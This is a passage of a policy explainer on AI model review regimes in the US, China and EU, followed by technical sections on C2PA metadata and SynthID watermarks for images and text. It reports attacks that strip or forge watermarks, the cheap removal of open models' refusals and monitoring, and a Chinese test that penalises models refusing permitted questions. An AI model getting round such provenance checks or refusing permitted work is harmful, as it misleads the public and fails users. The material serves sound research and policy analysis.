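A government can publish its testing framework without the test questions, which have to stay secret to remain useful. De Mooy points out that export rules have long specified the technical limits above which a product needs review, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. A model's hacking ability is harder to express as one number than key length is, but officials could still say which abilities count, how long a review lasts and how a company can appeal.

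### Assessment and filing in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice, such services include ordinary chatbots. Research and internal use need no filing.

The company first tests its own service or hires somebody to do it. The detailed instructions are in TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee published in February 2024 and that formed the basis of a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. The document lists 31 risks, including content that incites subversion, discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and violations of privacy. It sets these minimum requirements:

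| What the company checks | Questions to prepare | Sample to test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |

A model can therefore pass even if it gives unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and answers 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse. The third test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, where an anxious developer might block too much.

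The company then sends the results, its test questions and its list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the file and put questions to the model themselves. If the regulator accepts the filing, the service appears on a public list. A firm that builds its product on a model already on the list normally goes through a simpler registration. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the process took months.

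China has published more precise pass marks than the United States, but most of its test questions concern what a chatbot tells its users. A model could pass them all and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, so the Canadian company from the earlier sections would learn little from passing about whether its assistant could help a hacker. A failure rate of 10% would also be far too high for instructions on growing a pathogen.

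### The dispute over licensing

Supporters of mandatory review object that a voluntary scheme lets the least careful company stay out. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) welcomed the June order's design but criticised it for not making participation compulsory. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, and still did on the day the government forced it to withdraw its models. It wants the law to set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Large developers may find such a law easier to comply with than small ones, since they already have the staff to work with government testers.

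The Trump administration's order presents voluntary cooperation as a way to strengthen security without burdening companies with regulation. Voluntary testing can start quickly and change as models do, without waiting for Congress, and companies may share more with a partner than with an authority that can punish them. AISI's record supports part of this argument, because companies have let it attack their safeguards for years and have used what it found. But companies can ignore the findings or withdraw.

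The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, opposes government vetting before release. It argues that a government that can hold up a company's revenue can extract concessions, which may begin with safety tests and end with demands about what a model can output. Its main example is China, where a registration process became a licensing regime. The argument has some force, because China's test standard directly checks for political content. But the comparison doesn't show that a law limited to hacking and biological weapons, with appeals to independent courts, would develop the same way.

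In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or their uses. A regulator would examine how a company handles risk in general. This would cause fewer delays and cover models that a company uses only internally. But it would be less likely to catch a dangerous ability that appears unexpectedly in one model, unless the regulator could also demand tests of that model.

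### Does the United States already have a licensing system?

Many critics argue that the United States now has a licensing system without a law establishing it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order an involuntary approval system on 26 June, and the Center for American Progress reached much the same conclusion later in the summer. The first think tank leans right and the second leans left, so the criticism is not simply partisan.

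The order could not have created a compulsory licence on its own. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed a new law or an existing legal authority, which the order does not invoke, and courts would otherwise have quickly blocked the requirement. The June directive relied instead on export controls, which were poorly suited to fixing a flaw in a model's safeguards because their stated target was foreign nationals.

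The larger concern is that the government can treat companies differently without explaining why. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, early access to a new model. It offers no evidence that this has happened and concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. But Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, so the lack of published reasons invited suspicion. About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by August, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

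De Mooy and the Center for American Progress would accept government review if the law limited it. De Mooy wants a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless the government names a legal power to stop it and explains why. The company would also get written reasons and could appeal. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn it. Under either proposal, Anthropic would at least have known in June what it had to fix.

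### Delay and Chinese competition

Opponents of review also worry about competition. RANE warns that limits on releases and exports could slow American companies and help Chinese ones develop and sell competing models. The effect depends on how far ahead the American companies are. In 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models from China, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 30-day delay would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead.

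This is probably an upper estimate for a single review, because a developer can continue its own tests and prepare the launch while the government examines the model. The EU model code already suggests 20 business days for most tests, which is nearly as long. A review without a firm end date would do more damage, because a company could not plan around it. Customers also suffer when a government withdraws a model after release. Anthropic's customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days, and businesses that had built products on it had no warning.

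### Open-weight models

Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours and add a new filter before restoring it. If the company had published the model's parameters, people would have kept their copies, and the filter would have protected only those who chose to use it. AISI found that attackers can cheaply remove an open model's trained refusals and switch off any additional monitoring.

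The American framework does little about this problem. A developer could voluntarily show the government an open model before publishing it, but Chinese developers have little reason to. Some experts told Axios that the exemption for open models could even help Chinese companies, which make many of the best ones. Requiring licences for open models would also be difficult, because an American law cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from posting a file that people elsewhere can copy.

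Governments can still test such models as soon as they appear. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models in hacking ability. Hospitals and banks can learn from a result like that how much time they have to strengthen their defences, although it can't prevent misuse. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer", and strong safeguards on the leading closed models help lengthen it.

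### Who is independent enough to judge?

Under the June order, the NSA's director decides whether a model meets a standard the agency helped write. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch their mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. The centres have secure buildings and don't depend on money from AI companies, but they rely on government contracts, so they would be better at correcting technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

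Private testers have the opposite problem, because they need the developer's permission and often its staff's help. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned contact with one of them, METR. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said they had broken rules on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). The three dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

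Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. The case matters for testing either way, because outside evaluators have to ask employees how a model was trained, which safeguards were active and whether a strange result has an innocent explanation. Employees who fear for their jobs will give shorter answers. A company and its tester could reduce that risk by agreeing in writing before the test what staff may disclose and whom they can ask if unsure.

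## Marking images, audio and video

Testing takes place mostly before release, but marking continues for as long as people use the model, because every new picture or recording needs its own mark.

Under the European Commission's marking code, signatories must mark most images, audio and video with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The code requires both because its drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four of the AI Act's criteria. Metadata can hold a detailed record that anyone can verify, while a watermark is harder to remove but holds much less information.

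The code requires only one mark for physical products that generate mainly instructional content and stop it from leaving the device. A company may also replace the two marks with a single technique in future if it can prove to the authorities that the technique works at least as well.

### Signed metadata

The code does not name a format for the metadata. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA's format fits the description. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, defines a record that software builds in four steps:

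1. The program that makes or edits the picture writes a set of statements, such as "an AI model created this image".
2. It calculates a hash of each statement and of the image data. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the data, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different string.
3. It lists all the hashes in one document, called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key and attaches the whole package to the file.

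When software later opens the picture, it repeats the calculations. In the order C2PA lists, it checks the signature, the time stamp and whether the signer's certificate is still valid. Then it checks the statements, the records of any earlier images that went into this one, and finally the image data. If someone has changed "AI model" to "camera" in a statement, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If they change the claim as well, the signature check fails, because they don't have the key.

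A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements and that nobody has altered them or the image since, but not that the statements are true. *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature normally comes from the maker of the software or camera, not from the person named in the record. It is an optional extension that lets photographers, for example, add proof of their own identity.

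The value of a record also depends on who signed it, since anyone can create a key and sign a false statement. The specification leaves the choice of trustworthy signers to a separate trust list, according to imgkey, an anonymous technical guide. Even a trusted signer can make mistakes. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its Z6III camera after a photographer found a way to make it sign images it had not taken.

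The EU code only requires the record to show whether AI generated or altered the content. It encourages companies to add the name of the system, the company, the time and the type of edit. Signatories must also try to preserve any metadata already in a file that a user uploads for editing, and their terms of use must forbid people from removing it.

China requires more information than Europe does but less protection against tampering. Its labelling measures call for hidden metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, names the service or gives its code, and includes a reference number for the item. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them or a cryptographic signature. Somebody with an ordinary metadata editor could therefore replace one company's name with another's, and a reader might have no way to tell. The Chinese record is more useful than the European one for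 tracing an unaltered file to its source, but it is much easier to falsify.

### How a watermark works

Google's SynthID is a family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. In the image version, one neural network, the encoder, makes faint changes to a finished picture, and another, the detector, checks for them. *SynthID-Image* describes how Google trains the two together. The encoder marks a picture, and a program then crops, compresses or otherwise edits it at random. The detector receives edited pictures both with and without a mark, and classifies each as marked or unmarked. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the detector's mistakes.

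In mathematical form, training looks for an encoder *f* and a detector *g* that minimise the average of

ℓ(*g*(τ(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(τ(*x*)), −1), provided that *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε.

Here *x* is the original picture, τ is a random edit, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The final condition limits *d*, the visible difference between the original and marked pictures, to a small amount ε.

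Raising ε makes the watermark sturdier but easier to see. Storing more information in the watermark makes it harder to recover after the image is edited. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, stores 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. That is enough to tell a very large number of customers or images apart, but not to hold a paragraph about the image's history.

Google tested how visible the watermarks were by showing people marked and unmarked pictures separately and asking them to look for flaws. Each method received 10,000 ratings. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws of the eight methods tested. StegaStamp, an older research method, added the most, although it resisted noise and compression extremely well.

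Logos, sketches and nearly uniform images are difficult to mark invisibly because they have little detail in which to hide a signal, and a company may choose to leave them unmarked. Small edits are also difficult to mark. When Google added SynthID to an editing tool in its Photos app, it warned in *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) that changing the colour of a small flower in the background might alter too little of the image to mark and detect.

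Other methods build the watermark into the process that generates the picture. They can avoid any loss of quality, but may make the pictures less varied, and each new model may need its own detector. Google chose to mark finished pictures so that one system would work for all its models. Its SynthID system takes the same approach to other media, marking the frames of a video and the waveform of an audio file.

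### From the generator to a social network

Suppose someone uses the Canadian company's assistant to make a realistic picture of a flooded railway station, and the company applies both marks to it. The table follows the picture through several steps.

| What happens | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The user saves the original file | Valid | Present |
| The user crops it in software that supports C2PA | The software can add a new signed record that refers to the first | Usually survives |
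| The user crops it in other software | Disappears, or fails the check because the image data has changed | Usually survives |
| A friend takes a screenshot | Lost, because a screenshot is a new file | Usually survives |
| The friend uploads the screenshot to a social network | Nothing left to preserve | Usually survives compression |
| A stranger attacks the watermark deliberately | Nothing left to remove | May disappear |

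Uploading the original file would make the metadata more likely to survive, but only if the network keeps it. OpenAI lists edits, uploads, screenshots and format changes among the ways metadata can be lost, according to maxrave.dev's *OpenAI adds SynthID watermarking and previews a public image verification tool*. OpenAI therefore added SynthID watermarks to its images in May 2026, alongside C2PA records.

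The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the SynthID mark was still detectable in a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell after people had taken screenshots of it and shared them on several platforms. One case doesn't give a success rate, but it shows that the watermark can survive outside a laboratory, with no control over how people handle the file.

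The watermark can also help recover the lost metadata. C2PA uses the term "hard binding" for an exact hash of the file and "soft binding" for a watermark or visual fingerprint that leads back to the record. If the company keeps a copy of the record in a database and puts the record's reference number in the watermark, software can read the number from a screenshot and look up the record. This works only while somebody maintains the database.

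Some companies also keep fingerprints, which are short numerical descriptions of the pictures they have generated. They store these separately from the picture files, so nobody can strip them out. But accidental matches become more common as the collection grows. If two unrelated pictures matched once in a trillion comparisons (an invented figure), about one in six searches against 180 billion fingerprints would produce at least one false match. The EU code treats fingerprints as optional, and they cannot replace the two required marks.

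### Compression, cropping and other ordinary edits

Google tested SynthID-O and seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of edit. It set the detectors so that each wrongly flagged about 0.1% of unmarked images under the harshest edits. The table gives the share of marked images that the detectors found.

| Type of edit | SynthID-O, random strength | SynthID-O, harshest strength | The seven others, harshest strength |
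|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Loss of quality, as in compression | 99.99% | 99.99% | 76–100% |
| Changes of position or shape, as in cropping | 99.98% | 99.97% | 15–76% |
| Several edits combined | 99.96% | 98.06% | 4–56% |
| Average of all edits | 99.98% | 99.72% | 54–83% |

These are Google's figures for its own product, which it trained to withstand edits of this kind. The other methods might have done better if their developers had chosen the edits. The photographs were also real, not AI-generated. Even so, the differences are too large for these choices to explain easily, particularly for cropping and combined edits.

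They also help explain why experts describe watermarks so differently. In *Transparency as Architecture*, Schmitt, Kruse and colleagues (2026) argue that compression, resizing and cropping often damage watermarks, so current methods are not robust enough for the AI Act. That fairly describes several methods in Google's comparison, but not SynthID-O.

Detecting a watermark is easier than reading the information in it. Under the harshest combined edits, SynthID-O recovered 89.5% of the individual bits, which leaves about 14 of 136 wrong. The software could usually detect the mark, but it might not be able to read the reference number without extra bits for correcting errors.

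Audio watermarks seem to be less secure. *SoK: How Robust is Audio Watermarking in Generative AI Models?* (Wen et al., 2025) tested nine watermarks against 22 types of distortion and attack, and none withstood them all. When a fraudster uses a cloned voice on a phone call, the network compresses the sound, so a company that sells voice cloning should test its watermarks on phone calls as well as on clean files.

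### What the code requires companies to test

The EU code requires signatories to test their marks before launch and regularly afterwards. It lists three groups of ordinary changes:

- changes within the picture or recording, such as compression, noise, screenshots and voice enhancement
- changes that move or stretch it, such as cropping, rotation, mirroring and a different pitch or speed
- copies made through the physical world, such as printing and scanning a picture, filming a screen or recording a loudspeaker.

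Detection must still work if someone changes only part of the content, for instance by blurring faces for privacy. Companies must also assess deliberate attacks that remove a mark, alter it, copy it onto other content or regenerate the picture without it. The photo-editing firm can rely on its model supplier's tests if they meet the code's requirements.

The code sets no pass marks. Companies use their own tests and report error rates until there are recognised benchmarks. But the AI Act refers to the state of the art, so Google's results could become an informal standard. A company whose detector found 54% of edited images would then have to explain why it had not licensed something better.

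By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it practical to check for several companies' watermarks. They can do this, for example, by sharing a detector or by adding a public signal that software can use to choose the right detector.

### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants to remove a watermark can keep changing the image until the watermark is gone, and may accept a slight loss of quality. *UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) tested one attack on seven watermarks from the research literature. The attacker did not know which watermark an image carried and had no access to its detector. After the attack, even the most robust watermark was detectable in only 43% of the images.

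A competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference had a similar result. The winning team, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with very little loss of quality. In some tasks the entrants knew which type of watermark they faced, and in others they had no information about it. Both results come from skilled researchers, and an ordinary user would probably do much worse unless somebody had published a tool that made the skill unnecessary.

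Neither success rate applies directly to SynthID. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) assesses it favourably, though the full title adds that the watermark "doesn't solve AI misinformation". Google trained SynthID against some attacks that regenerate the picture, but acknowledges that perfect security is impossible. It aims to make attacks too expensive to carry out at scale for people who can use the detector but cannot inspect it. The detection figures in the table above cover ordinary edits, so 99.7% is not the chance that a mark survives a determined attacker.

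Google opened its detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Public access helps readers, but it also lets attackers check whether an attack has worked. Limiting the number of checks reduces that risk.

Attackers may also forge a mark. If a politician's supporters could copy a watermark onto a genuine, embarrassing photo, they could cite the detector's result to dismiss the photo as fake. SynthID makes this harder by adapting each mark to its image, so a mark copied from one image should not work on another. A company can also require a match with its stored fingerprints before confirming that an image came from its model.

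Security problems in a watermark are difficult to correct after release. Google can update its detector at any time, but it can't update the watermarks in pictures people have already downloaded. If someone discovers a weakness in an old version of the encoder, every downloaded picture marked with that version will still have it.

### The impossibility result

Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker with realistic computing power can remove any watermark without seriously reducing the content's quality.

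The proof assumes the attacker has two tools. One judges whether a picture is still a good response to the original request. The other makes random changes to the picture, a reasonable share of which must preserve its quality. The proof also assumes that a manageable number of these quality-preserving changes can turn any good picture into nearly any other.

The attacker repeatedly changes the picture and keeps only the versions that the first tool accepts. Eventually the picture is close to a random choice from all the good responses, whatever it looked like at the start. A useful detector must rarely report a mark in such a random picture, or it would constantly flag unmarked ones. If its false-positive rate is 0.1% and the final picture's distribution is within one percentage point of truly random, the detector will report a mark at most 1.1% of the time. The attacker needs neither the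 secret key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

This is a strong argument against any law that relies on watermarks to stop determined forgers. It applies much less to the people who share most AI-generated pictures, because they never try to remove the mark. They crop, compress and screenshot the pictures, and a good watermark survives all of these.

The attack may also make the picture useless to the forger. Many different images would be good responses to "a flooded railway station", so the attacker could end up with a picture of a different station. A forger who needs a particular senator in a particular room must reject every change to the face or the room. The proof applies only if random changes can lead from one acceptable picture to another, which may no longer be possible when far fewer pictures are acceptable.

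The attacker also has to make and judge many versions, which makes the attack harder. Zhang and colleagues expect both tools to improve as AI does, so this protection will probably weaken.

### Open-weight generators

It is easier for a forger to use a generator that doesn't add a watermark than to attack a watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls the software around it. The original release of the image generator Stable Diffusion added its watermark in a separate step, which users could switch off by deleting one line of code.

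Signed metadata is no better here, because the signing key would have to be on the user's computer, where the user could copy it and sign anything. The EU code therefore relaxes its rule on protecting keys for software that runs locally. For open-source systems, it is also enough for the documentation to tell users not to remove metadata.

One proposed solution is to train the watermark into the model's parameters, so that there is no separate watermarking step to delete. This would at least mark the output of people who use the model unmodified. But further training can remove the watermark. Hu and colleagues (2024) did this to a well-known method in *Stable Signature is Unstable* while keeping image quality high.

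Publishing a watermark's encoder or detector creates another risk, because attackers can study the open version and may learn how to attack related closed ones. Google therefore has a security reason to keep SynthID's main models private, even though an open version would be more useful to small developers.

A second answer is to regulate whoever turns the model into a product, as the AI Act does. This covers a company in Lyon that builds an app with the model, but not a person who runs the model at home. Websites that distribute models could also refuse to host tools made to remove marks. The EU code bars its signatories from offering or promoting such tools, but the people who make them are unlikely to sign it.

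A third approach is forensic detection, which looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident. It needs no cooperation from the developer, but the code's drafters judged it too immature to meet the Act's requirements. Finally, cameras can sign genuine photographs. This would help a news agency to prove that its picture is real, but it would not help to verify the billions of genuine photographs without a signature.

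### How many generators add marks?

The best independent count is from March 2025, 17 months before Article 50 took effect. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that 19 (38%) had adequate watermarking and only four (8%) had adequate labels for deepfakes.

OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark in May 2026, and Apple added it to images from its Image Playground app and some AI-edited photos in iOS 27.2, according to Chawake (2026), in *iOS 27.2 adds hidden SynthID watermark to AI images on iPhone*. By May, Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to Tarre (2026), in *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*. By October, the number of images and videos had risen to more than 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion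 images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

Google's total doesn't show what share of all AI-generated content is marked, because nobody knows how much unmarked content exists. The independent count gives a small website the same weight as a generator with hundreds of millions of users, so the share of marked pictures may have been well above or below 38%.

Companies have had little commercial reason to add marks because disclosure may discourage people from using their tools, as Fábrega and colleagues point out. The legal duty gives companies operating in the EU a reason to add them, and customers accept invisible marks more easily than a logo. In August 2026 Google began letting users remove the visible mark from its AI content, while the hidden one stays in place (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*).

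## Watermarking text

A watermark is harder to hide in text than in an image, because an image has many thousands of pixels that can change slightly without anyone noticing, while a reader sees every word. Plain text copied from a chat window also loses any metadata, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. A language model often has several equally good words available, and its choices among them can form a pattern that only someone with a secret key can find.

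### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Grey" and "overcast" are both likely next words, while "sugary" is not. If "grey" had a probability of 70% and "overcast" 30% (invented figures), the software would pick "grey" about seven times in ten.

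Some watermarks change these probabilities. In the best-known version, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software divides the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list, then raises the model's scores for the green tokens. The previous token determines the division, so the lists change at every step (Souverain, *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe*, 2025). If "overcast" is green and the boost doubles its odds, its probability rises from 30% to about 46%.

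The detector repeats the divisions and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, and 130 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 texts. Watermarking slightly changes how the model writes, and a strong boost can make it choose a worse word.

Other watermarks leave the probabilities unchanged and replace only the source of randomness. Ordinarily, the software might draw a random number between 0 and 1 and write "grey" if the number is below 0.7. With the watermark, it calculates the number from the secret key and the last few tokens. The choices still look random to anyone without the key, but someone who has it can check whether the words fit the calculated numbers more often than chance would explain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a method of this kind in 2022.

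Steering the randomness with one fixed key also makes repeated answers to the same question more alike, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out. This doesn't show in any single answer, but somebody who asks for ten slogans in ten separate chats may get less variety.

Developers can also mark text after the model has written it, by swapping synonyms or inserting invisible characters, but anyone who knows about the characters can delete them. Or they can train the pattern into the model's parameters, as with pictures. Souverain compared all these approaches in 2025 and concluded that none yet met the AI Act's four criteria.

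### The tournament in SynthID-Text

Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, steers the randomness. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) announced it in May 2024, and Google has used it in its Gemini chatbot since that year. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token by a knockout tournament. A version with three rounds works like this:

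1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to calculate a number, called the seed.
2. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round. "Grey" might get 1 in the first round, 0 in the second and 1 in the third.
3. It draws eight candidates using the model's ordinary probabilities. The same token can appear several times, so "grey" might fill six of the eight places.
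4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round wins, and the software settles ties at random.
5. The four winners meet in the second round and the last two in the third. The model writes the token that wins the final.

The text therefore contains more tokens with a score of 1 than chance would produce. A detector looks for the mark by recalculating the scores and averaging them. It needs the text and the key but not the model, so checking takes little compute.

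Over the long run, the tournament does not change how often each word is chosen. Suppose again that "grey" has a probability of 70%. In a single match, both candidates are "grey" 49% of the time. The match is between "grey" and "overcast" 42% of the time, and across all possible seeds each word wins half of those matches. That gives "grey" 49% + 21% = 70%, its original probability. If three candidates competed in each match, the figure would fall to about 68%. Google offers such a setting for when a stronger mark is worth some loss of quality, but does not use it in Gemini.

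A phrase that recurs in an answer would produce the same seed each time and push the model towards the same next word, which can make it repeat itself in a loop. SynthID-Text avoids this by skipping the watermark whenever the last four tokens have already appeared together in that answer.

Google's experiments generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates per token, but software can calculate the outcome without drawing them all. On one small model, the watermark increased the time per token by 0.57%.

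Fitting the watermark into a commercial service can be harder, because many services save time by letting a small model draft several tokens for a large one to accept or reject. Dathathri and colleagues devised two ways to combine this drafting method with the watermark. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the service, while the other keeps the speed but may weaken the watermark.

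### A worked example

The strength of the watermark depends on how much choice the model has. Let *C* be the probability that two draws from the model's next-token distribution give the same token. If "grey" and "overcast" each have a probability of 50%, *C* = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one token has a probability of 100%, *C* = 1.

In a tournament with a single round, the software draws two candidates. With probability *C* they are the same token, which is equally likely to score 0 or 1. With probability 1 − *C* they differ, and the winner scores 1 unless both candidates scored 0, which happens a quarter of the time. The probability that the winning token scores 1 is therefore

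*C* × 1/2 + (1 − *C*) × 3/4 = 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4.

With *C* = 0.5, marked text should have an average score of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text. The averages vary by luck, so the detector needs a threshold. Delbianco and colleagues use one that keeps the false-positive rate at or below a chosen level α for a text of *n* tokens:

1/2 + √(ln(1/α) / 2*n*).

For 200 tokens and a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the threshold is about 0.607. An unedited watermarked text would exceed it about 70% of the time.

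Suppose someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random. Each score depends on its own token and the four before it. All five are unchanged with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, and otherwise the score becomes a coin flip. The expected average falls to 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.59, or about 0.574. This is below the threshold, so the detector would miss the watermark in about five texts out of six. The text would need about 420 tokens for the detector to have an even chance of finding the watermark.

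The required length grows quickly as the model's choices narrow:

| The model's typical choice | *C* | Expected average | Tokens for even odds, unedited | Tokens for even odds, 10% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally likely words | 0.25 | 0.688 | 65 | 190 |
| Two equally likely words | 0.5 | 0.625 | 150 | 420 |
| One word at about 85%, another at 15% | 0.75 | 0.563 | 590 | 1,700 |
| One word at about 95%, another at 5% | 0.9 | 0.525 | 3,700 | 10,600 |
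| Only one possible word | 1 | 0.5 | Never | Never |

Halving the signal quadruples the length, because luck averages out only with the square root of the number of tokens.

Making each score depend on fewer tokens would protect the watermark better against editing. If each score depended on a single token, replacing 10% of the text would lower the average only to about 0.613. But an attacker could then work out the pattern more easily by studying a lot of marked text, and use it to remove the mark or forge it on text the model didn't write.

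Real systems use more rounds and better tests than this example. The threshold of 0.607 is conservative. Exact coin-flip probabilities would allow about 0.585, which cuts the length needed for an even chance of detection after editing from 420 tokens to about 250. Each extra round adds evidence about the same token, though later rounds add less because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice. Google also trained a detector to weigh the evidence from different rounds. But the example assumes that two words are about equally likely at every step, whereas most sentences contain many tokens that are nearly certain.

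### The 200-token rule

The EU marking code requires signatories to watermark free-form text (plain text outside any file) if it is longer than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. The watermark is the only mark the code requires for such text, because it cannot hold metadata. Text inside a PDF, Word document or web page also needs signed metadata.

The law firm Freshfields reads the code as requiring no watermark on shorter text. PPC Land reports that the code's drafters expect the length threshold to fall as methods improve. But the European Commission's guidelines on the Act itself exempt only very short outputs, such as single words and captions. A company that has not signed the code may therefore have to justify leaving a 150-token product review unmarked.

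A text just long enough that a company must watermark it may still be too short for a detector to recognise the watermark. The European Commission accepts in the code that the watermark may be less reliable on such texts, and therefore lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts.

Delbianco and colleagues tested the limit in a simulation with a one-round tournament. When they replaced 10% of the tokens, their detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of marked texts with 200 tokens, compared with 90% of those with 3,200. It was inconclusive for about two-thirds of the 200-token texts.

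Tests on real models gave similar results. Nemecek and colleagues ran the public version of SynthID-Text on two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their detector detected the watermark in 39% of unedited 200-token answers from each model, and in 56% to 59% of 400-token answers. They used the simple average score rather than Google's trained detector, which might have done better.

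These figures mean that the code leaves a large gap for short texts. A company could publish hundreds of fake 100-word reviews without having to watermark any of them. If the reviews were 160 words long, they would need a watermark, but a detector might well fail to confirm it in any particular review. Watermarking is much better suited to longer texts, such as news articles and student essays.

### Code, facts and other predictable text

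Some long texts also leave the model little choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so the watermark cannot influence the next word. Computer code has many such points, because changing one symbol can break a program. Anthropic expects its watermark to appear less in code than in other text, though code comments allow some choice of wording.

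Nemecek and colleagues measured the effect on 364 programming problems. A randomly chosen marked program had a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, where chance would give 50%. For prose, the figures were 78% and 82%. The programs were also short, and between 25% and 31% were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

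The study treats this as a legal compliance problem for companies. But the European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, so a company whose watermark barely appears in code is probably not breaking the law. The guidelines do not exempt predictable prose, such as a list of historical dates.

Whether a watermark survives therefore depends on more than the text's length and the amount of editing. In the simulation by Delbianco and colleagues, two sets of texts were both 1,600 tokens long and had 15% of their tokens replaced. The detector could not decide in 5% of cases for the set with more choice and in 52% for the set with less. A company that advertises how well its watermark survives editing should also state what kind of text it tested.

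This weakness may grow as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. The same watermark could then work less well on a developer's newest model, so the developer would have to test it again with each release.

Findings conflict on whether text watermarks work equally well across languages. Google found that SynthID-Text performed consistently, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations in 11 languages in which both quality and detection varied. The Canadian company from earlier sections should therefore test French and English separately.

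### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

Google tested the watermark on real users by sending a random share of Gemini requests to a model with the watermark and an equal number to one without it. It then compared the feedback on about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

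The live test was very large, but a thumbs-up is a crude measure because most people would not click a button over one slightly worse adjective. Google also ran the test itself and published only overall figures, so a problem confined to poetry or legal drafting might not have shown up.

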